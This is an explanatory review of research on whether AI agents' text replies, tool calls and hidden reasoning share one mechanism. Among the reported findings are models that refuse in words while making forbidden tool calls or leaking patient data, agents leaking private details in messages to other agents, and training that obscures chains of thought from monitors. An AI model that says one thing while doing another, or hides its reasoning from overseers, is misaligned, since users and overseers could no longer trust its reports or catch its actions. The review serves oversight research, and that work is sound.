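Activations can hold much more information than text can. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits ($\log_2 100{,}000$). For each token, one layer of Llama 3 8B produces 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, although much of that may be redundant.

In mathematical models of agent teams, activations from another agent still count as an observation, because the receiver's policy can depend on them. In practice, they differ from ordinary observations more than text does. A language model reads a text message through the same input as a file or a test result, but activations enter partway through the network, in a form that nothing else in the agent's surroundings would produce. A model that received activations from a copy of itself might be able to use them much like the results of its own earlier computation. Different models would probably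 need a trained converter between them, which would be a dedicated channel.

Sending activations is also less like choosing an action, because a sender that passes on its whole hidden state doesn't have to decide what to say or how to phrase it. It therefore has less need for a communication subsystem. The receiver still has to work out which parts of that state are relevant and whether to trust them.

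## When an agent's words and its tool calls disagree

If a single decision process controls both what an agent writes and what it does, an agent that refuses a request in words should also refuse to carry it out. Safety researchers have tested this prediction repeatedly, because a refusal is easy to recognise and a tool call leaves an exact record.

A mismatch between an agent's words and its tool calls isn't always evidence against a single process producing both. In the games that Shi and colleagues studied, models that broke their announcements had usually written down both the announcement and the different move beforehand, so one plan could have produced both. A mismatch that serves no purpose is stronger evidence against a single process. For example, an assistant gains nothing by writing "I can't open that file" while opening it for the person who asked.

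### Refusals that come with a forbidden call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six language models simulated tools for work in six fields, including finance, law and drug trials. The tools returned invented data. Software flagged calls that a model shouldn't have made, such as a query for individual patients' records, and checked whether the model's last reply refused the request or revealed personal data. Each run therefore had one of four outcomes. The table shows how often each occurred when the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) contained no safety guidance.

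| Model | No forbidden call | Forbidden call, reply refuses | Forbidden call, reply reveals personal data | Forbidden call, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 2% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 21% | 46% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 4% | 48% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 4% | 42% | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 8% | 46% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 7% | 57% | 13% |

Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each request was authorised, 1.0 per cent of Claude's text refusals and 31.3 per cent of DeepSeek's came with a forbidden call, with the other models in between. Most of the user prompts were adversarial, so ordinary requests would probably produce fewer forbidden calls.

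These figures don't show that the models contradicted themselves, because a model could make several calls before its last reply, and Cartagena and Teixeira scored only that reply for refusal. The model might have fetched the data, seen that it was confidential and refused to pass it on. They argue that exploration is an unlikely explanation when a model makes just one forbidden call, as it did in 76 per cent of the cases that persisted under the safety instructions. But a model that fetched the data once and then withheld it would also make just one call.

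In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) avoided this problem by counting refusals written in the same turn as the call, before the model had seen any result. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a tool that fetches a web page. Each prompt contained an address and a plainly worded request to use the page for something harmful. Depending on the model, they fetched the page for 8 to 90 per cent of these requests, compared with 95 to 100 per cent of requests to summarise the same page. Overall, the models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6 per cent of the harmful calls. The rate ranged from zero for Mistral 7B, which made only 23 such calls, to 46.6 per cent for Mistral Nemo. However, fetching a page does little harm by itself, and a careful assistant might reasonably read it before deciding what to do. Refusing to make a payment while making it would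 be a clearer contradiction.

### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers in chat with their actions when they had tools. Its 2,304 prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and came in groups of three with the same intent. In each group, one prompt was for a chat without tools, one was an ordinary request with tools available, and one put extra pressure on the model. Half of the groups were harmful and half benign, so each condition had 384 harmful requests.

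The tools included `change_grade` and `retrieve_patient_record`. Twenty fixed rules determined which calls were unsafe, such as those that asked for protected health data. The rules flagged only 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of runs with benign requests, depending on the model.

The main measure is the share of refused requests that nevertheless led to an unsafe call when tools were available:

$$D = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}.$$

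The table gives the results for ordinary requests. Its last column follows from the published figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat ($D$) | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

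Qwen refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools it made an unsafe call for 150 of those 289. Llama refused about as often in chat and made unsafe calls less than half as often. All five models were less likely to make an unsafe call for a request they had refused in chat, so their words and actions weren't independent. Command R's rate is low partly because it called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

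Some of these models also contradicted themselves within a single response. In one ordinary run, a user asked Gemma to "quietly pull a patient's full record" without submitting an access request. Gemma replied that it could not do this, cited privacy law, and asked for the patient's ID number. In the same response, it called `retrieve_patient_record` with an invented ID, requesting protected health information. The tool had not yet returned anything, so the contents of the record can't explain the contradiction.

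### A refusal signal inside the network

To investigate the cause, Gupta and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in each model. Arditi and colleagues had reported in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find one, researchers record the list of numbers that a layer computes just before the model starts its response. They average these lists over harmful requests and over benign ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

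$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}.$$

The strength of the refusal signal for a new prompt with activations $h$ is $h \cdot \hat r$.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for benign ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with activations of (3, 4) in chat would have a signal of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0. If making tools available changed the activations to (2, 2), the signal would fall to 2.8. Researchers could restore it to 5.0 by adding 2.2 times the direction to the activations.

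Despite its name, this direction separates harmful requests from benign ones rather than refused requests from accepted ones. Gupta and colleagues computed a second direction from refused and accepted harmful requests. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.86, where 1 means identical.

With tools available, the refusal signal became weaker in four of the five models, but not measurably in Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. In a randomly chosen pair of prompts, one that led to an unsafe call and one that didn't, the first would have the weaker signal 76 to 86 per cent of the time.

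Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13 per cent of unsafe calls in Llama, 20 per cent in Mistral, 24 per cent in Qwen, 34 per cent in Command R and 90 per cent in Gemma. In most cases where an unsafe call was prevented, the model made no call instead of a safer one, and 80 to 96 per cent of the remaining calls were unsafe. Strengthening the signal further could nearly eliminate unsafe calls, but it also stopped models from using tools for benign requests or made their output incoherent. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than whether the call is safe.

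Removing the direction made Command R refuse fewer harmful requests in chat (33 per cent, down from 68) and make more unsafe calls. It had the opposite effect on Qwen, which refused 94 per cent, up from 78, and made about half as many unsafe calls. In both models, removing the direction changed words and actions as we would expect if they shared a mechanism. Llama doesn't fit this pattern, because it refused less but also made fewer unsafe calls. The increase in Qwen's refusals also shows that the direction doesn't simply cause refusal.

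### Why refusals may not carry over

Differences between the prompts may explain the gap. Gupta and colleagues named specific tools in their prompts only when those tools were available, so the wording and the tools changed together. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole gap to the tools. A chat model might also decline to fetch a record partly because it has no way to.

Yu (2026) controlled the prompts more tightly in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, using identical prompts and rules in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Two models followed the rules perfectly in text but broke them in up to 85 per cent of cases when they had tools, even without adversarial prompting.

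In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept each harmful request the same and changed only the instructions around it and the available tools. They tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference by itself. Refusals fell by 6 to 39 percentage points when the models were shown the relevant tools but told to answer in prose, and by 16 to 84 points when they were told to use the tools. Qwen3-32B, for instance, refused 96.8 per cent of requests in chat, 81.1 per cent when shown the tools and 29.5 per cent when told to use them. Refusals that cited only a lack of tools made up at most about 5 per cent of responses to harmful requests in chat. However, the researchers used a language model to identify refusals in chat and a program that checked for tool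 calls in the other conditions, so differences in scoring may account for part of the gap.

Mismatched prompts probably enlarge the gap in some studies, but they can't explain why a model refuses and acts in the same response.

Safety training could explain that. Developers have mostly trained models to refuse by rewarding suitable text. This could make a model more likely to write "I can't help with that" without making it less likely to write a tool call, even if the same network produces both. In a related result, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a model to answer with a letter, as in a multiple-choice test, makes it less likely to refuse.

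Nawal and colleagues tested whether training on text alone could change tool use. They fine-tuned each of seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with normal answers, with no tools in any of the examples. The rate of harmful calls dropped by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, by 54.8 in Hermes-3 and by 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and these models still used the tool for at least 94.9 per cent of benign requests. The other four models gave no clear evidence of transfer. Two stopped using the tool even for benign requests, one used it less often for them, and one produced repeated tool-call tokens. Each result comes from a single training run, but the three successes would be surprising if separate processes controlled refusals and tool calls.

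Steering the models along a refusal direction found in text had similarly varied effects. It cut harmful calls by 71.4 points in Mistral Nemo and 33.3 in Hermes-3, but raised them by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Evidence from larger models also suggests that training affects how closely words and actions agree. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3's text was unsafe less often than GPT-5.2's (9.4 per cent compared with 17.0), but its tool calls were unsafe more often (16.8 per cent compared with 8.0). This is probably because OpenAI optimised GPT-5.3 for agentic coding, which may have made it readier to use tools of any kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals were a better guide to its actions. A safeguard that checked only its text left 2.4 per cent of its tool use unsafe, compared with 6.8 per cent for one that checked actions in advance. Checking text alone did little for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.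 None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the size of the gap between words and actions in those models is unknown.

Cartagena and Teixeira propose a third possibility, that the network has partly separate mechanisms for text and tool calls. They point to runs in which GPT-5.2 withheld personal details from its reply but included them in its tool calls. A single process might also produce this behaviour if it had learned that readers shouldn't see such details but that tools need them to work.

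Rodríguez and colleagues looked directly for separate mechanisms. A direction that separated harmful from benign requests in chat also separated them when tools were available, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. The models therefore still represented the harm, but they were less likely to refuse with tools than in chat when the harm signal along this direction was equally strong. The difference was largest for requests with the weakest harm signal.

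They then selected neurons in late layers that contributed more to the harm signal in chat, and others that contributed more when tools were available. In all seven models with a standard architecture, disabling the chat neurons weakened the signal more in chat than disabling the tool neurons did, and the reverse was true with tools. This resembles a double dissociation, but the experiment measured a signal inside the network, not whether the model refused or acted. The neurons might also respond to the format of the prompt, which differed between the two conditions. A similar test on attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, didn't consistently find a separation.

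The results therefore count against both a completely undivided process and two independent ones. Text-based safety training and partly separate mechanisms could both contribute to the disagreement, since training that mainly rewards written refusals might strengthen the mechanisms behind those refusals and leave those behind tool calls largely unchanged. Rodríguez and colleagues can't tell at which stage of training the difference arises.

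### When the tool call is a message

Even a complete separation between text replies and tool calls would not amount to a communication subsystem, because an email that the model sends with a tool is a message, just as a refusal addressed to a user is. The tools in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiments included `send_email` and `post_message` alongside tools for deleting files and transferring money, so the experiments compared two output formats that both include communication. A safeguard that checked only a model's replies would miss the messages it sent with tools.

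Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that Qwen3-8B treats sending an email much like other uses of tools. They gave the model pairs of programming prompts that differed by one verb. It called a tool when asked to "write" a function and gave an ordinary reply when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of prompt, just before the first token of its response. Adding this difference made the model start a tool call on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped the calls on every "write" prompt.

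The same direction also worked for searching the web, querying a database and sending email, after the researchers adjusted its strength for each task. In 100 new pairs of prompts for each task, adding it always started a tool call and subtracting it always prevented one. A random direction of the same strength changed none of these decisions.

The experiment tested only whether the model began a tool call, so the network could still use separate mechanisms to choose the recipient or write the email. But a communication subsystem would have to serve both sending an email and answering the user, and at the point where Qwen3-8B either calls a tool or replies, this direction groups sending an email with querying a database, not with answering the user.

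## Hidden reasoning and the final reply

Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which developers often hide from the user. The model writes the reply, but not the chain of thought, for someone else to read. Comparing the two is a little like the private-log test, which checks whether an agent can still write a sentence when it has no audience. If training gives a model a separate subsystem for communicating, the reply might depend on that subsystem more than the chain of thought does.

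### What the format imposes

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the reasoning as the text between two special markers and the reply as everything after them. The markers are tokens that the network reads and writes like any others. The surrounding software uses them to select what to show the user.

The same network writes both parts. If $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the reply, the probability of the whole response is

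$$P_\theta(z \mid x)\cdot P_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Both factors use the same weights, $\theta$, and the reply depends on the reasoning. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model generates the two in the same way, but training gives them different purposes. Developers usually reward the reply, and the reasoning only has to help produce a good one.

Developers don't always keep to this. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

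The format therefore determines the order of the reasoning and the reply, what the user sees and, usually, what earns reward, but not how much the network's processing changes after the closing marker. The marker is like the label that distinguished acting from communicating in the converted two-door problem. A network can use it to switch between two procedures, or it can produce both parts in much the same way.

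### Reasoning as working state

Levy and colleagues argue that reasoning text need not explain how a model reached its answer, even when it reads like an explanation. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. Such a person would probably write down intermediate results, perhaps in private shorthand, and do much of the work without recording it.

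A language model has a similar limitation, because only the text carries information from one step to the next. (Models do store some earlier calculations, but only to avoid repeating them.)

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that occurs in counting problems. It starts with $C_0 = 1$, and each later number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}.$$

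A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can calculate the next number as $14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42$. It needs every number on the list, but the list doesn't show how it got 42, because the formula isn't there. The list might also be incomplete, since a program could work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second. The symbols might not mean what they appear to mean, either. For example, a program could add 10 to every number before storing it and subtract 10 before using it.

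On this account, the reasoning has to be useful to the same network a moment later, while the reply has to make sense to a reader. That alone could give them different styles, even if the same parts of the network produced both. Levy and colleagues also suggest that training on human text may encourage models to reason in words that mean roughly what they seem to, but they leave this open.

A model's reasoning affects its reply. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on questions whose answers included a particular element more than 99 per cent of the time. After the researchers inserted hints to omit that element into the reasoning, two Qwen models included it in fewer than 15 per cent of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 included it in about 26 or 44 per cent, depending on the type of hint.

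### Instructions that work only in the reply

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) introduced CoT-Control, a test of whether models that can control how they write their replies can do the same in their reasoning. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to solve a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".

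In the version presented at the 2026 ICML conference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like the one about "chromosome" 5 per cent of the time. The researchers' earlier summary gave 2.7 per cent for the model's reasoning and 61.9 per cent for its replies. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports scores between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent for 13 models. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a score of 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

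Kwon and colleagues found a similar gap in a separate test of 300 questions and six kinds of instruction. On average, six open models followed 15.6 per cent of instructions when they applied to the reasoning and 57.3 per cent when the same instructions applied to the reply. Qwen3-235B followed 25.0 per cent for its reasoning and 78.7 per cent for its replies.

Length accounts for some of this gap. Suppose a model told to avoid commas still writes one every thousand tokens on average, in both its reasoning and its reply. It would avoid commas throughout a 100-token reply about 90 per cent of the time, but throughout 3,000 tokens of reasoning only about 5 per cent of the time.

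But length doesn't explain the results for every instruction. None of the six models ever put its reasoning in JSON, a structured data format, when told to, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON for 75 per cent of its replies when told to. Models don't ignore every instruction about their reasoning, though, since DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language it was told to use.

Training can widen or narrow the gap while the markers stay the same, which suggests that much of the gap is learned. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, control over reasoning fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Kwon and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 11 to 27 per cent by fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning that followed instructions.

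### Frontier models gain control

By late 2026, this inability was no longer typical of the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens, which removes most of the effect of length. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the CoT-Control instruction in 1.7 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent. In one example, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating upper- and lowercase letters throughout, as instructed. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra followed the instruction in 93 per cent of samples and Sol in 48 per cent.

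Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas OLMo's fell. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it published the system card. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant pressure on the reasoning by grading it directly, and quite confident that changes to the network's architecture weren't responsible.

The increase coincided with an improved ability to solve problems without any reasoning text. The UK institute estimated that, working this way, Astra has an even chance of solving competition mathematics problems 30.9 minutes long, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

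This suggests a possible explanation that doesn't require separate parts for thinking and speaking. If a model relies on its reasoning text as working state, an instruction about the wording interferes with its reasoning. A model that can do more of the reasoning inside the network has more control over what it writes. The ICML paper's finding that control declines on harder problems fits this explanation.

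It probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Kwon and colleagues found that the gap between Qwen3-235B's reasoning and its replies was 69.8 points on school mathematics and 26.2 on hard competition problems. If this were the whole explanation, the gap should be smallest on easy problems, where the model should need its written reasoning least. Training that taught the model to follow instructions mainly in replies could explain why the gap is so large there.

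In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over its reasoning. They also found that models are better at solving problems without written reasoning if they predicted text better before reinforcement learning or have certain changes in architecture. They expect these trends to make reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing.

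Astra has greater control over its reasoning style, but its reasoning still doesn't read like its replies. The UK institute found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's or GPT-5.5's and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear. A model can therefore reason in a distinct style and still be able to change it on request.

### Differences in confidence, content and activity

Reasoning and replies also differ when nobody gives the model instructions about them. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, measured how confidently models chose each token. If $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to token $t$, they calculated

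$$\frac{\ell_t - \bar{\ell}}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole response. A positive value means that the model was more confident than usual for that response. In tests of five models on mathematics, the share of tokens with positive values was 3 to 20 per cent higher in the answer than in the reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues interpret the reasoning as a search and the answer as the decision that follows it. The order of the two parts could produce this difference even if the same machinery produces both. After a model has written "so the total is 42" in its reasoning, it can predict the "42" in its answer with near certainty.

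The hidden reasoning and the final reply also contain different kinds of thinking. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) used a language model to label the steps that seven reasoning models took on 3,138 mathematics problems. The labels came from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme used in education that runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. Human annotators largely agreed with the labels.

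The reasoning usually began with recalling and interpreting the problem, then applying a method, and ended with checking the result. In DeepSeek-R1, for example, 32.9 per cent of the steps applied a method and 18.6 per cent evaluated something. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues describe the replies as a compressed version of the reasoning. A person who works through a problem on paper and then writes out a neat solution does something similar, and nobody would infer from the two documents alone that different parts of the brain wrote them.

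In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, either with its usual reasoning or with the reasoning left empty. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. With reasoning, activity was concentrated in fewer features. Among the 20 most active features, the average activation was about 9 and the highest about 75, compared with 11.7 and 60 without reasoning.

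Cheng and colleagues then suppressed the three most active features while the model was reasoning. This consistently damaged its mathematical formatting as well. They conclude that reasoning and formatting rely on overlapping representations instead of separate modules.

This is only weak evidence about thinking and speaking. Cheng and colleagues trained a different autoencoder for each mode, so some of the differences in activity may come from the autoencoders. They also compared responses with and without reasoning, rather than the reasoning and reply within one response. Finally, they suppressed the features only during reasoning, so any damage to the final answer could have come from the faulty reasoning before it.

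### How training a reply changes the reasoning

Training experiments test more directly whether the reasoning and the reply are independent. In *feedback spillover*, training applied only to the reply also changes the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

Suppose the reward $R(y)$ depends only on the reply. Reinforcement learning tries to increase the average reward, $J$, by adjusting the weights in the direction of the policy gradient:

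$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\left(\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) + \sum_{j}\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_j \mid x, z, y_{<j})\right)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the model's responses. Each term in the sums is the change in weights that would make one token more likely. The sum over $i$ covers the reasoning tokens, and the sum over $j$ covers the reply tokens. Because $R(y)$ multiplies both sums, a high reward makes everything in the response more likely, including reasoning the grader never saw.

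*Parametric spillover* comes from the sum over reply tokens. This sum changes $\theta$, which the model also uses to write its reasoning. If training makes a word less likely in replies, it may become less likely in the reasoning too.

*Conditional spillover* comes from the sum over reasoning tokens, because some kinds of reasoning tend to lead to replies with higher rewards. Suppose a model loses 1 point whenever its reply contains a certain word, and half of its chains of thought contain that word. The word appears in 60 per cent of replies when it is in the reasoning and in 10 per cent when it is not. The average rewards are −0.6 and −0.1 respectively, so the overall average is −0.35, and reasoning with the word does 0.25 worse than average while reasoning without it does 0.25 better. Training therefore makes the word less common in the reasoning, even though the penalty applies only to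 the reply.

### Separating the mind from the face

Drori and colleagues tested a remedy called "mind and face", an idea they credit to Daniel Kokotajlo. One model, the mind, writes the reasoning with weights $\phi$, and another, the face, writes the reply with its own weights. The gradient for the mind is

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\sum_{i}\nabla_\phi \log P_\phi(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\right].$$

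The sum over reply tokens is gone, because changing $\phi$ doesn't change how the face words a reply to a given piece of reasoning. This blocks parametric spillover. Conditional spillover remains, because the face still reads what the mind writes and $R(y)$ still determines which reasoning becomes more common. In the example above, the mind would still learn to leave out the word.

A second remedy, reward targeting, deals with the conditional route. It splits the reward into a score for completing the task and a penalty for the content of the reply, and leaves the penalty out of the sum over reasoning tokens. Parametric spillover can still occur if a single model writes both the reasoning and the reply, so blocking both routes requires both remedies.

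Drori and colleagues tried the remedies on three tasks and averaged the results over ten training runs. In each task, the penalty discouraged replies that mentioned something the model needed or normally used to get the answer.

| Task | What the penalty discouraged in replies | Effect on the reasoning | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B solves a puzzle whose answer it can reliably find only in the program that checks it | Mentioning the program or reading its code | Mentioned this less often, though the model still nearly always gave the right answer | No spillover, and reward stayed high |
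| Qwen-14B factors the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
| Qwen3-4B answers questions using a hint | Mentioning the hint | Mentioned the hint much less often, though the model still used it | Mentions stayed about as common as without the penalty, but reward fell almost to zero |

These results show that the reply and the reasoning aren't independent, but not all of them show that the two share machinery. Parametric spillover requires shared weights, whereas conditional spillover can occur between two separate models if one reads what the other writes.

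The best measure of parametric spillover is the spillover that remains when a single model trains with reward targeting alone. On the questions with hints, reward targeting alone kept the hint visible in the reasoning, which suggests that parametric spillover was weak there. But the model also earned less reward, so it may have learned less from the training. The result could differ on the other two tasks or in larger models.

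Spillover might also have contributed to the changes in Astra. OpenAI believes there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, but rewards for well-worded replies could have affected the reasoning indirectly. OpenAI's system card doesn't report a test of this.

### Two styles from one system

The evidence fits one largely shared system that has learned two styles better than it fits separate parts for thinking and speaking. A model can learn to follow an instruction in one style and not the other, much as training can teach it to refuse in text without preventing the matching tool call. Astra's large gain in control, which OpenAI doesn't attribute to a change in architecture, is also easier to explain if the difference comes mostly from training.

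In Vaccargiu's terms, the closing marker may switch the network to a special procedure but not to separate hardware. Some neurons could still specialise in writing replies, though. None of these studies disabled the neurons that matter most for replies and then checked whether the network could still reason.

Even a clean separation of that kind might miss much of what communicating involves. A programming agent could work out in its chain of thought that a colleague doesn't know the database has changed, decide to tell them, and settle on what to say. The neurons that write the reply would only put that decision into words. Disabling them might not affect the agent's ability to decide whom to tell and what to say, which would be in the part called thinking.

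## Overseeing messages sent as tool calls

When an agent uses a tool to message a colleague, an overseer can see the message even if they never see the agent decide to send it. The surrounding software has to process the call to deliver the message, so it can also record the call, refer it to a person or block it. Systems differ in how much of this they do and in who can read the records.

### One message in Claude Code

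In the database example, the first copy of Claude must find the other copy before reporting that the change has finished. It calls `ListAgents`, and Claude Code returns the sessions it can reach. Claude Code finds sessions on the same machine by reading the files where each one registers itself. Claude then calls `SendMessage` with a name and the text. According to Anthropic, messages between sessions on one machine use a local connection, and only messages to other machines or to the cloud pass through Anthropic's servers.

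The receiving session can accept, refuse or hold messages. By default, Claude Code compares how the two sessions handle permissions, since some sessions ask the user before taking certain actions and others don't. Messages generally pass freely between sessions of the same kind, but need the user's approval to pass between different kinds. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, Claude Code normally drops the message.

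The user sees the sender's name and the first line of the message, and can expand it to read the rest. The receiving model gets the full text but none of the sender's files or earlier conversation. The usual permission rules apply to anything it does in response, such as running its tests against a new database. Administrators can disable `SendMessage` for a whole organisation, and another setting requires a person's approval before any message leaves the machine.

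A record that an agent sent a message doesn't prove that anyone received it. Before version 2.1.236, if a session sent a rapid burst of messages, Claude Code could report them as sent while the receiving session dropped them. It now refuses the extra messages and tells the sender.

Claude Code also has an experimental feature that lets a lead session start a team of other sessions. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that each agent has a mailbox file on the user's computer. In auto mode, which reduces permission prompts, a classifier reviews each message before delivery and can block it. Claude Code deletes the team's directory, including the mailboxes, when the session ends, so anyone investigating later would have to rely on the session transcripts.

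### OpenAI's encrypted messages and Agent2Agent

OpenAI offers a similar feature to developers who build on its models. Its *Multi-agent* describes a root agent that creates subagents, all of which can use `list_agents` and `send_message`. The record of each message names its author and recipient, but the text is encrypted, so developers can't read what the agents wrote.

The developer's program can't screen these messages before delivery either, because OpenAI carries out `send_message` on its own servers. A call to a tool that the developer defined, such as one that issues refunds, runs only if the developer's program executes it, so the program could decline. Developers therefore have more control over what the agents do with those tools than over what they tell each other. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, is more open. OpenAI's *Subagents* says that users can inspect each subagent's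 thread and that approval requests show which thread they came from.

Agents from different companies need a common format. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes an open standard that lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state. Version 1.0 also has an operation called `SendMessage` (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Every task has an identifier, so an overseer can follow it through several exchanges. Each agent publishes a card with its skills and address, and can sign the card cryptographically. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but not that its owner deserves trust.

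A2A deliberately leaves much about permissions undefined. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, notes that A2A doesn't define what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, has published a draft on agent authentication and authorisation, but it is only a working document.

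Official guidance on logging is similarly incomplete. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends distributed tracing, which links the records that different services keep of the same request. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that logs the steps an agent takes. But Ghumare warns that the agent receiving a request may use further tools through other software, and that each layer keeps separate records.

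### What a message log can reveal

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a standard format for messages between agents, with a sender, a recipient, a time and one of eight types, such as "inform", "request" or "propose". The types resemble the speech acts in Cohen and Perrault's planner. An overseer could use the types to find, for example, every request one agent made of another. However, *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that most deployed systems keep poor records, which often omit approvals and handoffs between agents.

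*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a healthcare case in which such a record mattered. A scheduling agent produced an appointment confirmation that would have passed any check of its output. But the agent had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent when delegating part of the work.

To measure how common such leaks are, they tested teams in which a coordinator delegates to workers, using five models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 1,000 scenarios included private information and a list of the details the task required. Any other private detail in a channel counted as a leak. Final outputs leaked in 27.2 per cent of runs, shared memory in 46.7 per cent and messages between agents in 68.8 per cent.

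At least one of the three leaked in 68.9 per cent of runs. An auditor who read only final outputs would miss the leak in 41.7 per cent of all runs, which is about 61 per cent of the runs with a leak. The paper's abstract understates the problem by giving 41.7 per cent as the share of violations missed. An auditor who read only the messages would catch nearly all of the runs with a leak. The standard is strict, though, because it counts details that an agent passed to another agent that didn't need them, even if nobody outside the team saw them.

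Checking every message can use a lot of tokens. *BRA-Audit* (2026) proposes a system that maps how information flows between agents during a run and places its checks where they would most reduce the spread of bad information. The system used 17.2 to 40.6 per cent fewer tokens than heavier defences.

### Messages outside the messaging tool

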